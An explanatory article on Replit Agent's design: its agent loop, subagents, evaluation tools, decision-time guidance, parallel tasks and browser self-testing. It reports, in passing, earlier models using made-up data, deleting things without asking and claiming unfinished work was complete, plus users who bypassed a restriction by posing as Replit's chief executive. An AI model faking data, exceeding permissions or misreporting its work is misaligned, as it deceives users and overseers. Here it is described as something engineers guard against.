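# How Replit Agent is built, according to Replit's engineers and partners

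## What Replit Agent is and how its first version worked

Replit Agent, sold by the American company Replit, is a coding agent, a program that builds a working web application from a request in everyday language. Someone can ask for a page that collects names and email addresses for a restaurant's waiting list, and the agent will write the code, set up the database, run the result and put it online. Before the agent, Replit's main product was a code editor in the browser, along with the servers that ran users' code, and the agent works inside that environment. Replit tells users in its documentation that they need no technical knowledge. Everyday work is free up to an allowance, and two paid modes, Power and Max, use stronger models.

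Michele Catasta, Replit's president and head of AI, said in an on-stage interview with LangChain, *Building Replit Agent v2* (2025), that Replit's target customer cannot program. Users were then on track to create about a million applications a month, though many were only trying the product out. Those who stayed mostly built internal tools for their companies or software for their own profession or hobby, and some had spent hundreds of hours on one project without writing a line of code. The share of users who edited code by hand had fallen from about one in four early on to one in ten, and Catasta wanted it to reach zero.

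Replit gives each major redesign a number:

- September 2024: Replit releases the first version, which works on its own for a couple of minutes at most.
- February and March 2025: version 2 reaches early-access users at the end of February and everyone else in late March. Runs of 10 to 15 minutes become common.
- 10 September 2025: Replit announces Agent 3, which tests the apps it builds in a real browser.
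- 11 March 2026: Replit announces Agent 4, which takes over more of the coordination of a project.
- 17 November 2026: Replit launches Missions, in which many agents work towards a goal that the user sets, within a fixed budget.

Nearly everything publicly known about the agent's design comes from Replit or companies that do business with it. Replit publishes product announcements, a changelog, documentation and a separate engineering blog, Frontier, which carries longer technical pieces such as *Inside Replit's New Sandbox Engine, Part 1* (Chávez, Dellaluce and Abdulhussein, 2026). Its engineers also give talks, sometimes at suppliers' events. Catasta's session *Evaluating and improving Replit Agent at scale* (2026) was part of an Anthropic event, with an Anthropic employee as the other speaker. Suppliers also write case studies. The fullest account of the 2024 design is LangChain's *Transforming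 how users build software from scratch, to code, to application*, which ends with a pitch for the tools LangChain sells for building and monitoring agents. Mastra, which makes a competing framework and has its own Replit story, has the same commercial interest. Such case studies are advertising even when accurate, because suppliers choose satisfied customers and write about the problems their products solved. The descriptions of mechanism are probably sound, since they match what Replit's engineers said in talks. Claims about how much something improved deserve more suspicion, because they usually come without a measurement.

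### The agent loop

A language model only produces text. It becomes an agent when ordinary software around it carries out what the text asks for. Engineers often call that software a harness. In the RLHF Book's *Basics of LLM Tool Use and The Road to Today's Agents*, a lecture from an online textbook, the harness is the loop that executes the model's requests and feeds the results back. One turn of the loop goes like this:

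1. The harness sends the model the user's request, some standing instructions and a list of tools, such as editing a file or running a command.
2. The model answers with a tool call, a request to run one of those tools with particular arguments.
3. The harness runs the tool and adds the output, error messages included, to the text so far.
4. The model receives the longer text and chooses the next action, or stops.

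The text grows with every turn, but a model can process only a limited amount at once. Engineers measure this limit, called the context window, in tokens (words or pieces of words).

Replit began with the simplest loop of this kind, which researchers call ReAct, for "reasoning and acting". The model writes its reasoning, acts, observes the result, and reasons again. If the app crashes because a package is missing, the model observes the error message, and the sensible next action is to install the package.

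### From one agent to three roles

The single loop began to have problems as the team gave it more tools. Catasta said this was because everything a model is shown gives it another chance to choose wrongly, in a 2024 talk that the software company ZenML summarised in *Building a Production-Ready Multi-Agent Coding Assistant*. If an agent only needs to change one line in a file, showing it the database and deployment tools as well doesn't help, and it may pick one of them.

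So the team split the work among several agents. A manager agent oversaw the workflow. Editor agents changed files, each handling a specific coding task. A verifier agent checked the outcome and could run static checks (which look for errors in code without running it), take screenshots and interact with the app. Each agent got the smallest possible task and only the tools and instructions it needed for that task. Catasta advised using no more than three or four agents, because with more, a team risks losing control of what the system does.

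The verifier often asked the user whether the app was working. "We don't strive for full autonomy," Catasta told LangChain at the time, a position Replit has since largely reversed. Asking users was partly a defence against compounding errors. If each step succeeded 98% of the time (an invented figure) and failures were independent, a 50-step run would have about a 36% chance (0.98 to the power of 50) of finishing without a mistake. Catasta also said that reliability dropped off at around 50 steps, and concluded that the agent should get as much done as possible in the first few.

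The agent had several ways to recover from problems and asked the user only as a last resort. When a tool call failed, the harness passed the error message back to the model so it could try again. Every five steps, the agent also checked whether it had made any progress. If it hadn't, it could return to an earlier state and start over, in the hope that a little randomness would lead to a better result.

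### Tool calls written as Python

The most unusual part of the 2024 design was that the model called tools by writing code instead of using the function calling that OpenAI and Anthropic offer. In function calling, the developer describes each tool in a fixed format, and the model returns a structured record with the tool's name and a value for each argument. Replit had more than 30 tools, each needing several arguments, and found these calls unreliable. Its engineers tried reordering the arguments and renaming parameters so that the names would nudge the model towards the right reasoning, before switching to calls written as code.

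Replit's engineers designed a stripped-down version of Python for the model's tool calls. The model received the information it needed, reasoned in text, and then wrote the call. Replit's backend parsed the call and checked it against the expected form. If it didn't match, the system tried again.

An invented example shows the difference. As function calling, a request to edit a file might look like this:

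```json
{
  "name": "edit_file",
  "arguments": {
    "path": "main.py",
    "find": "app.run()",
    "replace": "app.run(host=\"0.0.0.0\", port=5000)",
    "restart_server": true
  }
}
```

In a Python-like language, the same request becomes:

```python
edit_file(
    path="main.py",
    find="app.run()",
    replace='app.run(host="0.0.0.0", port=5000)',
    restart_server=True,
)
```

Both forms carry the same information. The team says the second worked better because models were already good at writing code. Another reason may be that quotation marks inside the replacement text need backslashes in the first form, and one missing backslash makes the whole record unreadable.

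About 90% of tool calls were valid with this technique, according to ZenML's summary of the talk. A valid call is one that the parser accepts, and it can still edit the wrong file. The summary doesn't include the rate for function calling, so the size of the improvement is unknown. It is also unclear whether the 90% includes retries, which matters because one retry would raise a 90% success rate to 99% if failures were independent.

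Replit used the restricted language to work around a weakness in the models of 2024, and replaced it in the agent's second generation. Looking back a year later in *The 3 Pillars of Autonomy*, Catasta (2025) said that model providers had put a lot of effort into tool calling and that Replit built the second generation on their native version. The worry about complicated tools remains, at least in part. James Austin, a Replit engineer whose talk ZenML summarised in *Building and Scaling Production Code Agents*, pointed out that an ordinary programming interface can have many fields without harm, but every extra field on an agent's tool is one more thing the model can get wrong.

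### Prompts, memory and models

Replit's prompts in 2024 were long, with detailed instructions and few-shot examples (worked samples of the task). Replit marked off the sections with XML tags (labels in angle brackets) and wrote long instructions in Markdown, a simple text format common in models' training data.

To keep all this within the context window, the team dropped irrelevant material and used context compression, in which a small, cheap OpenAI model replaced earlier parts of a session with a summary. They compressed the context when work passed from one agent to another and after a step succeeded, keeping only a high-level description of that step.

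Editing files was the hard part, because the model has to change the right lines and leave the rest alone. Replit first tried fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on examples of one task. LangChain reports that this brought no breakthrough, but that switching to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic's strongest coding model at the time, did. In 2025 Catasta said that new models were arriving every couple of months, too fast for fine-tuning to be worth much of the team's time.

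The early agent created files one at a time, at 20 to 30 seconds per turn of the loop, so a new user waited six or seven minutes to see anything. In a mode called Rapid Build, the model instead wrote 10 to 15 files at once from templates, then returned to the normal loop to fix small errors. According to ZenML's summary of Austin's talk, Rapid Build cut the wait to under two minutes.

Replit Agent no longer uses any of those models. Version 2 ran mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with smaller models for side jobs, and users could not choose the model. Catasta explained that Replit tuned its prompts very closely to one model, so offering three would have meant writing three sets of prompts. That objection had evidently weakened by July 2026, when Replit (2026) announced in its changelog that users could pick the agent's primary model. A month later, Replit's *Intelligent Model Routing* (2026) introduced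 automatic selection, which matches a model to each task as the work goes on. Replit says that in its own tests, this gave the same quality as the previous version of its Max mode at 65% lower cost.

The free mode runs on GPT-5.6 Luna, a low-cost OpenAI model. When a task needs more reasoning, Replit can switch to the larger GPT-5.6 Sol and then return to Luna, according to OpenAI's *Replit expands access to software creation with GPT‑5.6 Luna* (2026). An 80% cut in the price of Luna's tokens helped persuade Replit to use it, Forlini (2026) reported in *Replit taps OpenAI's low-cost Luna model for new 'Free Mode'*. Paying users have a wider choice of models, and screenshots in Replit's *Model selector* guide show Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and the Chinese model Kimi K3 alongside GPT-5.6 Sol.

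In October 2026, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, declared the company's collaboration with Anthropic over and said that OpenAI's models were consistently better at vibe coding, the practice of building software by describing it. Insiders said that the collaboration still existed, according to the German report *Streit um Partnerschaft* (2026). The agent was still using Anthropic's models on 2 December, when Replit posted a fault notice for it under the heading "Anthropic Models Facing Issues", which the outage tracker Pingoru copied in *Anthropic Models Facing Issues* (2026).

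### How engineers find faults

Before the launch, Replit invited about 15 developers and influencers to try the agent. When they complained about problems, engineers examined the traces, which are the recorded sequences of model calls, tool calls and results in each run. Replit had built the agent's workflow on LangGraph, LangChain's library for defining workflows, and recorded the traces in LangSmith, LangChain's monitoring product.

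The traces ran to hundreds of steps, more than LangSmith could comfortably display. In *Pushing LangSmith to new limits with Replit Agent's complex workflows in LangGraph*, LangChain says it responded by making large traces load properly. It also added search within a single trace, so that an engineer investigating a tester's complaint could filter by keyword instead of scrolling through every call. A new thread view joins the separate traces of one conversation, which makes it easier to see where a user got stuck.

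Replit also used traces to rerun failures. Each trace recorded the agent's full state at every step, so an engineer could load the step where things went wrong, rerun it with changed code and see whether the agent behaved differently.

Debugging was still hard. In the 2025 interview, Catasta compared the state of the field to the assembly-language era of programming. Dashboards can show that a tool fails half the time, but to find out why the agent made a bad choice, engineers may still have to read the entire input and output as a last resort, perhaps 100,000 tokens.

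Failed runs are hard to detect. An agent stuck in a loop doesn't crash, and a user who leaves in frustration looks the same in the logs as one who leaves satisfied. Ordinary monitoring also won't catch users who trick the agent, as some did with the early version by claiming to be Replit's chief executive running a test to get past its list of unsupported frameworks. Austin's team looked for signals in what users did. The system logged each rollback to an earlier state of the project as a probable mistake, and angry messages also counted as a warning. Feedback buttons were nearly useless because pressing one felt like "screaming into the void", whereas a rollback gives the user something in return.

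### From vibes to evaluations

The team admitted that it launched the first version "based on vibes". Employees used it heavily, and it seemed good enough for an early-access release. The only number the engineers had tried to improve was the score on SWE-bench, which tests how well an agent resolves reported issues in large existing codebases. Replit's users wanted to start from nothing and change things quickly, so a better score didn't mean a better product. Austin compared SWE-bench to the SAT, the American college entrance exam, which measures something real but is of little use in judging whether someone can do a particular job.

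Working by feel also makes infrequent failures easy to miss. Austin noted that a failure that occurs 5% of the time will appear, on average, once in 20 runs. There is still a 36% chance of not seeing it in those 20 runs, and it takes 59 runs to have a 95% chance of catching it. At two to three minutes per run, checking a single change that many times takes two to three hours.

As the group working on the agent grew from 3 engineers to about 20, Replit wrote its own evaluation harness, mostly in Python. The harness started many copies of the product in parallel and had a second agent use them through a browser, as a user would. Engineers anywhere in the company could add a test in plain English. Many tests came from faults they had already seen. For example, the models of the time kept "correcting" GPT-4o to GPT-4 in users' code, because GPT-4o came out after their training data ended. Replit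 also required an example trace with every code change that affected the agent, so that engineers new to language models could learn how it behaved.

The present system is much larger. Replit described it in a post that Plushcap's *June 2026 Summaries* (2026) dates to 23 June 2026, and ZenML summarised the post in *Closing the Loop* (2026). Most changes to the agent now go through A/B tests, in which some users get the new version and others the old one. The results can be hard to interpret because a longer run may mean more useful work or an agent repeating steps without making progress. A second tool, Telescope, helps engineers interpret them. It uses a model to summarise what went wrong in each session and groups similar summaries, so engineers see clusters of related failures instead of thousands of separate traces. It once found a small but growing group of projects whose setup was failing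 silently. Agents proposed and tested a patch, and engineers, who still decide what ships, approved it the same day.

ViBench, an open benchmark for finished applications, is the part that outsiders can examine. Replit made it with Carnegie Mellon University and Georgian AI Lab. *ViBench* (Zhong, Vaezipoor and colleagues, 2026) takes its tasks from real Replit sessions covering 15 applications. A model gets only a description of what the user wants. An automatic evaluator then tests the finished app in a browser, and it agreed with human experts on 99% of 1,082 test steps. The best of nine models, Claude Opus 4.6, produced a fully correct app on the first try in 46% of cases, with GPT-5.2 at 42% and no open-weight model above 12%. Newer models have since replaced those two, so the scores are a record of early 2026. The results on extending existing apps may be more lasting. Adding features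 to a stable reference codebase was easier than starting from scratch, but seven of the nine models did worse when extending apps they had written themselves, because their earlier mistakes were still in the code.

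## How long jobs are planned, divided and kept on course

By late 2025, some runs of Replit Agent lasted several hours, which gave it many more chances to go wrong. LangChain reported that even in the much shorter runs of 2024, the later steps were less reliable than the first few.

Even rare errors add up over a long run. If errors were independent and the agent never repaired one, an agent with a 99% chance of success at each step would complete 200 steps without a mistake about 13% of the time. At 99.9%, it would do so about 82% of the time.

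Neither assumption is true of a real agent. It repairs many of its errors, but errors also cause other errors. If the agent sets up a database table badly, for example, every feature that uses the table becomes harder to build. Zhong and colleagues saw this in ViBench, where models had many more complete failures when they extended their own apps. Models have since improved at building apps from scratch. Vaezipoor reports in *Vibe Check* that by May 2026 Claude Opus 4.8 passed 87.8% of these tasks, compared with 46% for the best model in the original paper. The newer test covers 24 applications instead of 15, so the two scores aren't strictly comparable. Vaezipoor, whose employer Georgian is an investor in Replit, gives no newer score for models extending their own work.

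Testing catches mistakes in individual steps, but an agent can also correctly carry out a step that no longer serves the user's request. Replit tries to prevent this by controlling what is in the model's context window.

### Keeping the context small

In the 2025 talk on autonomy, Catasta said that most tasks, even ambitious ones, fit within a context window of 200,000 tokens. The agent doesn't need to keep everything it has seen in the window, because it can store information elsewhere and look it up:

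- The code is a record of what the agent has built so far.
- Documentation, which the agent writes along with the code, explains how the parts work.
- Plans and task lists, saved as files, preserve the overall goal and the remaining work.
- The agent can also save notes to files and read them back when they become relevant, a method that Catasta credited Anthropic with promoting.

Catasta based the 200,000-token figure on Replit's own experience and gave no count of tasks. In the talk, he also cited Anthropic's report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had stayed focused on complex work for more than 30 hours.

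Stored information can still get lost. In the forum post *Stopping Replit Agent from re-engineering your app every session*, a user warned that small but critical facts disappear when the agent summarises and overwrites its own documentation. In one of the user's apps, the agent kept wrongly assuming that the development and live versions shared a database. The user solved this by keeping reference documents that the agent doesn't rewrite unless asked. This is one person's experience, but any system that relies on summaries runs this risk, because an agent reading a summary can't tell what is missing.

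### Subagents

Replit also keeps the main context small by giving some of the work to subagents. A subagent is a separate agent loop that handles one limited job. The manager, editor and verifier of 2024 had fixed roles, whereas the main loop can start a subagent whenever it needs one:

1. The main loop starts the subagent with an empty context.
2. Replit's software gives it the least information that will do for the job.
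3. The subagent works until it has finished.
4. The main loop receives the result and carries on, without the subagent's intermediate steps.

Suppose the agent needs to know which part of an app sends emails. A subagent might read 30,000 tokens of code and return a 200-token answer (both figures are invented), so the main context grows by only 200 tokens. Replit found this separation almost essential for browser testing, because mixing code changes with browser actions confused the main loop.

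Catasta showed one measurement from real use, "memories per compression", which rose from about 35 to 45, and later to 50, after Replit introduced a new system for managing subagents. Catasta took this to mean that the agent needed to compress its context less often, but never defined the unit. If a memory is a fixed amount of session history, the agent now compresses the same history 22 to 30% less often. That would save money and lose fewer details, but the measurement doesn't show whether the finished apps improved.

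A drawback of delegation is that a subagent that starts with an empty context may lack something the main agent already knows. In *More cost-effective workflow policy prompts for Agent3*, another forum user complained that Agent 3 delegated too much and could have done some of the work more precisely itself.

### Instructions at the moment they apply

Standing instructions in a model's prompt also become less effective as sessions grow longer. This was true of the rules Replit could add to correct earlier models, which sometimes used made-up data to get through a task or deleted things without asking. *Decision-Time Guidance*, a January 2026 post on Replit's blog by Li, Kumar and colleagues, describes an alternative in which the model gets a short instruction only when it is about to make a decision that the instruction concerns.

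ZenML's *Decision-Time Guidance for Long-Trajectory Agentic Coding Systems* (2026) summarises Replit's explanation of why fixed rules become less effective over time. Models fall back on habits from their training, especially when the rules are long, vague or contradictory. They also give more weight to the beginning and end of the context than to the middle, so instructions in the middle lose influence as the text grows. Adding more rules eventually makes things worse, because each one uses tokens and the model has to work out which apply.

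Replit first tried putting instructions at the very end of the context, just before the model's next action. In one experiment, a short instruction encouraged the model to call several tools at once. The agent ran 15% more tools per loop when this instruction was at the end than when it was in the standing prompt. But these reminders interfered with each other. After the third or fourth, adding another helped less and sometimes did harm. When engineers combined a reminder not to use made-up data with three or more others, the model became less likely to comply.

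Replit added a classifier, a small program that sorts situations into types. It runs on a fast, cheap model before every turn of the agent loop. The classifier looks at the user's messages, recent tool results and patterns of errors, then selects the relevant instructions, if any, from a bank. The bank let Replit expand from four or five fixed reminders to hundreds, which engineers wrote in response to failures in real sessions. Each instruction is removed from the context after the model has acted, so old ones don't pile up.

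One such instruction tells the agent that the browser has logged something new and names the tool for reading it, but leaves out the log itself, which could be long. Another is for an agent that keeps trying the same failed repair, which Replit calls a "doom loop". It tells the agent to get a new plan from a second agent, which runs on a different model and hasn't seen the failed attempts. The stuck agent then only has to recognise a good plan, which is easier than coming up with one. Using a different model helps because models tend to prefer their own output.

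The 15% is the only measured effect ZenML found, and it came from moving a single instruction, before the classifier was involved. Replit reports significant improvements in planning, building, deployment and code quality, but gives no numbers.

Replit says that decision-time guidance costs 90% less than rewriting the prompt at every step. The main prompt stays the same, so model providers can reuse their earlier processing of it, which is called prompt caching. As ZenML notes, the figure doesn't compare guidance with an ordinary fixed prompt, which may be the more useful comparison. The classifier also adds some cost and delay, but Replit hasn't said how much.

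Replit prefers a classifier that intervenes too often to one that misses problems. It argues that false alarms do little harm because the model can ignore an instruction that doesn't apply. This fits poorly with its finding that extra reminders reduce compliance, and the argument probably holds only if the classifier rarely selects more than two or three instructions at once. Replit expects future models to need less of this help as they get better at noticing their own mistakes and following several instructions together.

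### Working in parallel

An agent that stays on course for hours can still be dull to use. Catasta described a user who writes a long prompt, goes to lunch and comes back hoping the agent has finished. Running several agents at once shortens the wait but raises the computing bill.

Part of the extra cost comes from repetition. Catasta estimated that parallel agents share about 80% of their context, since each needs to know about the same project. If four agents have 50,000 tokens of context each, 40,000 are common to all four and 10,000 are each agent's own. Together they process 200,000 tokens, of which 120,000 are repeats.

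Running agents in parallel also means combining their work. If two agents change the same lines of a file in different ways, they create a merge conflict, and a person or program has to decide what the file should contain. Professional developers resolve these conflicts regularly, but Catasta pointed out that Replit's users don't know what a merge conflict is. Most tools for parallel agents also expect the user to divide up the work. Replit planned for the agent in its next version to both divide the work and combine the results, and to choose tasks that were unlikely to overlap. Catasta didn't expect this to prevent every conflict.

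### Agent 4's planner, tasks and merges

That version was Agent 4. Zhong, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Agent 4*, describe its design in the abstract of a conference demo.

A central planning agent explores the existing code and interviews the user so it can find overlaps before the work starts. It then divides the request into a directed acyclic graph, a set of tasks joined by arrows. An arrow from one task to another means the second has to wait for the first. The graph is acyclic, meaning the arrows never form a loop, because tasks that waited for each other would never start. The planner can change the graph as the project goes on.

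Each task goes to an agent with its own fork, a full copy of the project's files, database and settings. Without separate copies, one agent could change a file that another was relying on without either detecting it. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) recommends that professional developers also give each agent its own working copy of the files. Conflicts then appear when someone merges the copies, and standard tools can detect them. Replit's forks also copy the database, so an agent can add a column to a table without breaking the other agents' versions of the app.

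A task agent can further divide its job among smaller subagents. These all work on the same files, which avoids making and merging more copies but means their edits can conflict. The agent therefore has to divide the work so that subagents don't edit the same things. According to GamesBeat's *Replit introduces Agent 4 to treat software development as creative work*, Agent 4 both runs separate tasks side by side and uses subagents to speed up a single large task.

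After the checks on a task, Agent 4 merges the task's changes into the main version by incremental rebasing. Rebasing means reapplying changes on top of a newer version of the project. Suppose tasks A and B both start from version 1, and the user accepts A first, which produces version 2. Task B's agent worked only from version 1, so Agent 4 reapplies B's changes to version 2. Incremental rebasing does this in small steps, which makes it easier to find the cause when something doesn't fit.

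If two tasks have changed the same file, the task board may show "Resolving conflicts" while Replit merges the changes and checks the result. GamesBeat reports that specialised subagents do this work. They consider what each task was meant to achieve, according to Replit's documentation page *Task system*.

The number of background tasks a user can run at once depends on their plan. Starter allows none, Core one, Pro up to 10 and Enterprise up to 64. A Core user can keep working in the main conversation while a background task runs, but any other background tasks have to wait.

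### An example with four tasks

Replit's *Build in parallel*, a guide for users, asks readers which of these tasks could run at the same time:

1. Add a dark mode switch.
2. Add a section for customer reviews.
3. Let customers reply to reviews.
4. Translate the app into French.

According to Replit, dark mode, reviews and translation are independent tasks, but replying to reviews depends on the reviews task. Replit detects this dependency itself and starts the replies task once the user has accepted the reviews section.

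But would the translation cover the reviews section? The translation agent starts with a copy of the project that has no reviews in it, so it can only translate the text that is already there. Meanwhile, the reviews agent works in a copy that is still entirely in English. After the merge, the page might contain these two headings (an invented example, in which `t` looks up the French text):

```jsx
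<h2>{t("opening_hours")}</h2>
<h2>Customer reviews</h2>
```

The translation task changed the first line and the reviews task added the second. If the two edits don't overlap, the merge succeeds and the app runs, but French visitors see an English heading. Merging tools can detect overlapping edits, which are text conflicts, by comparing lines. The English heading is a conflict of meaning, because each change is fine by itself but together they don't do what the user wanted. Zhong and colleagues list such "semantic inconsistencies" among the problems of running several agents at once. A browser test would catch the English heading only if it opened the French version and checked the reviews section.

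Similarly, if the reviews agent gives its section a fixed white background, the section will stay white when the user switches to dark mode.

The planner could avoid the language problem by asking whether the reviews should also appear in French, then making the translation wait, but that would take longer. If each task takes 10 minutes and the user accepts finished work immediately, doing all four in turn takes 40 minutes, and Replit's schedule takes 20. The total is 30 minutes if translation has to wait for reviews and replies. The planner could also keep the 20-minute schedule and add a short task at the end to translate whatever is new.

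Replit's guide still asks users to do some of the planning. It advises them to split a task if its description contains the word "and", and to do two tasks one after the other if they affect the same screen, such as redesigning the home page and changing the navigation. Catasta had wanted to spare users this work. Replit can now find many dependencies by itself, but users who understand how their requests overlap will probably get better results.

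### Several attempts at one task

Parallel agents can also attempt the same task, so that the system can keep the best result. Catasta called this a well-known way to improve performance given enough budget, and listed it among the features that parallel agents would make possible at Replit.

Replit has quoted a rise from 72% to 80% on SWE-bench as evidence for the method. The figures come from other companies' work and closely match those in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude 4*, where Claude Sonnet 4 scored 72.7% with one attempt per task and 80.2% with several. Anthropic discarded attempts that broke existing tests, then used a scoring model to choose among the rest.

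If attempts were independent, at least one of two would be correct about 93% of the time. The actual gain is smaller than that would predict, so either the attempts tended to fail on the same problems or selection sometimes rejected a correct answer. Selection may be even harder for Replit, because a new app has no existing tests to rule out bad attempts.

Extra attempts also use extra computing power, which could account for the improvement. Tan, Zhang and Zaharia (2026) controlled for this in *Parallel Environments for Agents*. Their system, which lets an agent branch into several copies of its working environment, solved 48% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, 15 percentage points more than single runs with the same computing budget.

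Replit has itself tried running the agent several times and choosing the best result. In an earlier talk that ZenML summarised, it said this made long runs much more accurate, but cost five times as much and took longer, which made it a poor fit for people who wanted quick feedback. Users can do something similar by hand. Replit suggests giving different designs for an app to separate tasks and keeping the one they like best.

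## How the agent tests its apps in a browser

An app can look finished when parts of it aren't connected to anything. Suppose the agent builds a waiting-list page for a restaurant and gives it this button (an invented example):

```jsx
<button onClick={() => setMessage("You're on the list!")}>
  Join
</button>
```

A guest who clicks the button sees a confirmation, but the code never saves the guest's name. Zhong, Zhao and Carelli (2025), in *Enabling Agent 3 to Self-Test at Scale with REPL-Based Verification*, call such features Potemkin interfaces, after the fake villages that Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great. Catasta calls them painted doors.

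In Replit's internal evaluations, more than 30% of features were broken when the agent first built them, and almost every app had at least one broken feature. These findings are consistent, because if 30% of features failed independently, an app with 10 features would have only about a 3% chance of having none broken. Replit gave no sample size or protocol, so outsiders can't tell what counted as a feature, what counted as broken or which models the agent used.

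The figure dates from 2025 and is probably too high for current models, since Vaezipoor reports that ViBench scores had risen sharply by May 2026. Those scores can't replace Replit's figure, though, because ViBench counts the tasks a model passes, not the features that break.

The agent's own report that a feature works is unreliable, because models sometimes mark a task complete when it isn't. In the first version, Replit asked users to check, but most didn't want to click through every button.

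### What each kind of check misses

Software engineers have many ways to check an app automatically, and most of them would miss the fault in the waiting list:

| Check | What it examines | Result for the "Join" button |
|---|---|---|
| Static analysis | The code, without running it | No warning, because the code is valid |
| Running the app | Crashes and error messages | No error, because the page loads and the button responds |
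| Unit tests | One function at a time | Pass, if the function that checks email addresses works |
| API tests | The server's response to direct requests | Pass, if the server saves a name that the test sends it |
| Browser tools | The page, one click or form field at a time | Can find the fault, but slowly |
| Screenshot-based models | The page as a picture | Can find the fault, but slowly and at high cost |

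API tests come close to catching this bug, but they call the server directly and skip the button. The server may be able to save a guest even though the button never contacts it.

Only the last two methods use the app as a guest would. In the first, known as computer use, a model chooses where to click from a screenshot, then needs a new screenshot to see the result. Browser tools instead use the DOM, the browser's internal description of the page, which lists every button and field. Developers usually give the model a fixed set of these tools, such as "click" and "fill in". Catasta objected that no fixed set covers every way of using a web page, and that it will lack the unusual interactions.

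Replit combines several of these methods. The agent builds apps to be easy to test, and most tests run code that clicks on the page, calls the server, reads logs and checks the database. The agent uses screenshots only when nothing else has worked.

### What happens in a test session

Replit has the model write Playwright code instead of choosing from a menu of browser tools. Playwright is a widely used programming library for controlling a browser and checking what a page does. Catasta said that models were very good at writing it. A session goes like this:

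1. The main agent decides that enough has changed to be worth testing and writes a short test plan.
2. A subagent receives the plan and starts with a fresh context.
3. The subagent writes a few lines of Playwright code and runs them in a notebook, an environment that executes code piece by piece.
4. It reads the result: a reduced version of the page's structure and any new log entries. It can also look things up in the database, but not change them.
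5. It writes the next piece of code, and repeats this until it has worked through the plan.
6. It returns a summary to the main agent, and Replit's software discards the rest of its context.
7. The main agent repairs whatever failed.

The notebook keeps its variables and its browser session between pieces of code. Programmers call this a REPL, for "read, evaluate, print, loop", hence the title of Replit's post. For the waiting list, the subagent might begin with this (again invented):

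```js
const email = `guest-${Date.now()}@example.com`;
await page.goto("http://localhost:5000");
await page.getByLabel("Email").fill(email);
await page.getByRole("button", { name: "Join" }).click();
```

The page now shows "You're on the list!" The subagent next checks whether the guest appears on the restaurant owner's page:

```js
await page.goto("http://localhost:5000/owner");
await expect(page.getByText(email)).toBeVisible();
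```

The second piece can use `email` because the notebook still has its value, and the same browser is still open. The last line waits a few seconds for the address to appear, then fails because it doesn't. The subagent can now query the database to find out whether the button failed to save the guest or the owner's page failed to show it. An ordinary test script would have stopped at the failure, and the subagent would have had to start a new browser and repeat the earlier steps to investigate.

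The subagent reads a reduced page structure because the full one can run to thousands of lines, mostly layout and styling. It gets only the new log entries, which also saves space. Its access to the database is read-only, so it can't insert the missing guest and then report that the app works.

According to Replit's user guide *App Testing*, the feature works only for full-stack JavaScript apps and for Python apps built with Streamlit, a tool for making simple data apps. It is off in the free mode. If a test reaches a login page, such as one for a Gmail account, the agent asks the user to take over the browser. If the user doesn't respond within 10 minutes, the agent skips the step, and ends the test if it can't continue without help.

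### Why testing needs its own context

Replit began automated testing before it had a mature system for subagents, so at first the main agent's context mixed code changes with clicks, page descriptions and browser errors. Catasta said that writing Playwright code alone didn't clear up the resulting confusion, so Replit also had to move testing into a subagent.

Zhong, Zhao and Carelli put the main agent's context at 80,000 to 100,000 tokens by the time testing starts. A model processes its whole context at every call, so a main agent starting at 90,000 tokens would process at least 2.7 million tokens over an invented test of 30 browser steps. A subagent starting at 5,000 tokens, also an invented figure, would process 150,000 over the same steps, plus whatever it reads along the way. Prompt caching makes the repeated tokens cheaper, so the difference in price is smaller than the difference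 in tokens.

### Thirty-six clicks in one call

Zhong, Zhao and Carelli explain the advantage of code with a calendar. Suppose a test has to choose a date three years ahead, and the calendar has only a button for the next month. With a tool that clicks once, the model has to call it 36 times and read the result each time. In code, it can write a loop:

```js
for (let i = 0; i < 36; i++) {
  await page.getByRole("button", { name: "Next month" }).click();
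}
```

This takes one model call. If each call took three seconds (an invented figure), the single clicks would take almost two minutes of model time, while the loop would take three seconds.

A developer could add a tool that clicks several times, but the next app might need dragging, or waiting until a counter reaches zero, and the list of tools would keep growing. Code can express all of these with what Playwright already offers. Browser testing uses code because a single piece of it can contain many actions and the logic that connects them. Replit's 2024 agent also called its tools by writing code, but it did so because models often got the standard format wrong.

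The subagent detects a failure only after the loop ends. If the calendar stops working after 12 months, for example, the subagent may need to go back and find where it failed. This usually still takes much less work than checking after every click.

### Cost, speed and "autonomy"

Zhong, Zhao and Carelli report a median cost of $0.20 per test session. They also give a rough estimate that a screenshot-based model would take 30 to 90 seconds and cost about $0.50 to fill in one form with five fields. The first amount is the measured cost of a whole session, while the second is an estimate for a small part of one. Replit gives no figure for the more expensive sessions.

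At launch, Replit's *Introducing Agent 3* claimed that the testing system was "3x faster and 10x more cost-effective than Computer Use models". The tenfold saving is plausible because a session equivalent to filling in four five-field forms would cost about $2.00 with a screenshot-based model, which is 10 times the median cost.

The speedup is less clear. About two months after the launch, Catasta said the system was roughly an order of magnitude both cheaper and faster, which would make it about 10 times as fast instead of three. Replit hasn't described the conditions of either comparison, so there is no way to tell whether the system had improved, the tasks were different or Catasta was rounding up. Both claims also use the slowest alternative as the baseline. Replit gives no comparison with ordinary browser tools, which would show how much the notebook itself contributes. Even after this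 work, Catasta described testing as "still very slow" and wanted it to run alongside coding so that users wouldn't have to watch an agent do nothing but test.

According to Replit's changelog entry *Agent 3 Launch*, the agent can work by itself for "up to 200 minutes". This figure is the maximum length of a run and doesn't measure how often such runs produce a working app. In the talk, Catasta similarly warned that running time shouldn't become a "vanity metric".

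The supplier Mastra credits Agent 3's self-testing with a "90% autonomy success rate", citing a talk by Luis Héctor Chávez, Replit's chief technology officer. Mastra doesn't define the term. It could mean the share of runs that finish without the user's help or the share of tests that pass after repairs, and these could be very different. Mastra also repeats the "3x" and "10x" figures but changes the comparison to "comparable models", which makes them sound more impressive than Replit's own version. Its claim that success rates rose from 80% to 96% concerns workflows that can continue after a server fails, not browser testing.

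### Who decides what to test

None of these figures measures how many faults the tests find. The closest published evidence comes from ViBench's evaluator, which controls the browser with the same notebook technique. Zhong and colleagues found 99% agreement between the evaluator and human experts. At that rate, if its mistakes were independent, the evaluator would still misjudge at least one step of a 20-step plan about 18% of the time.

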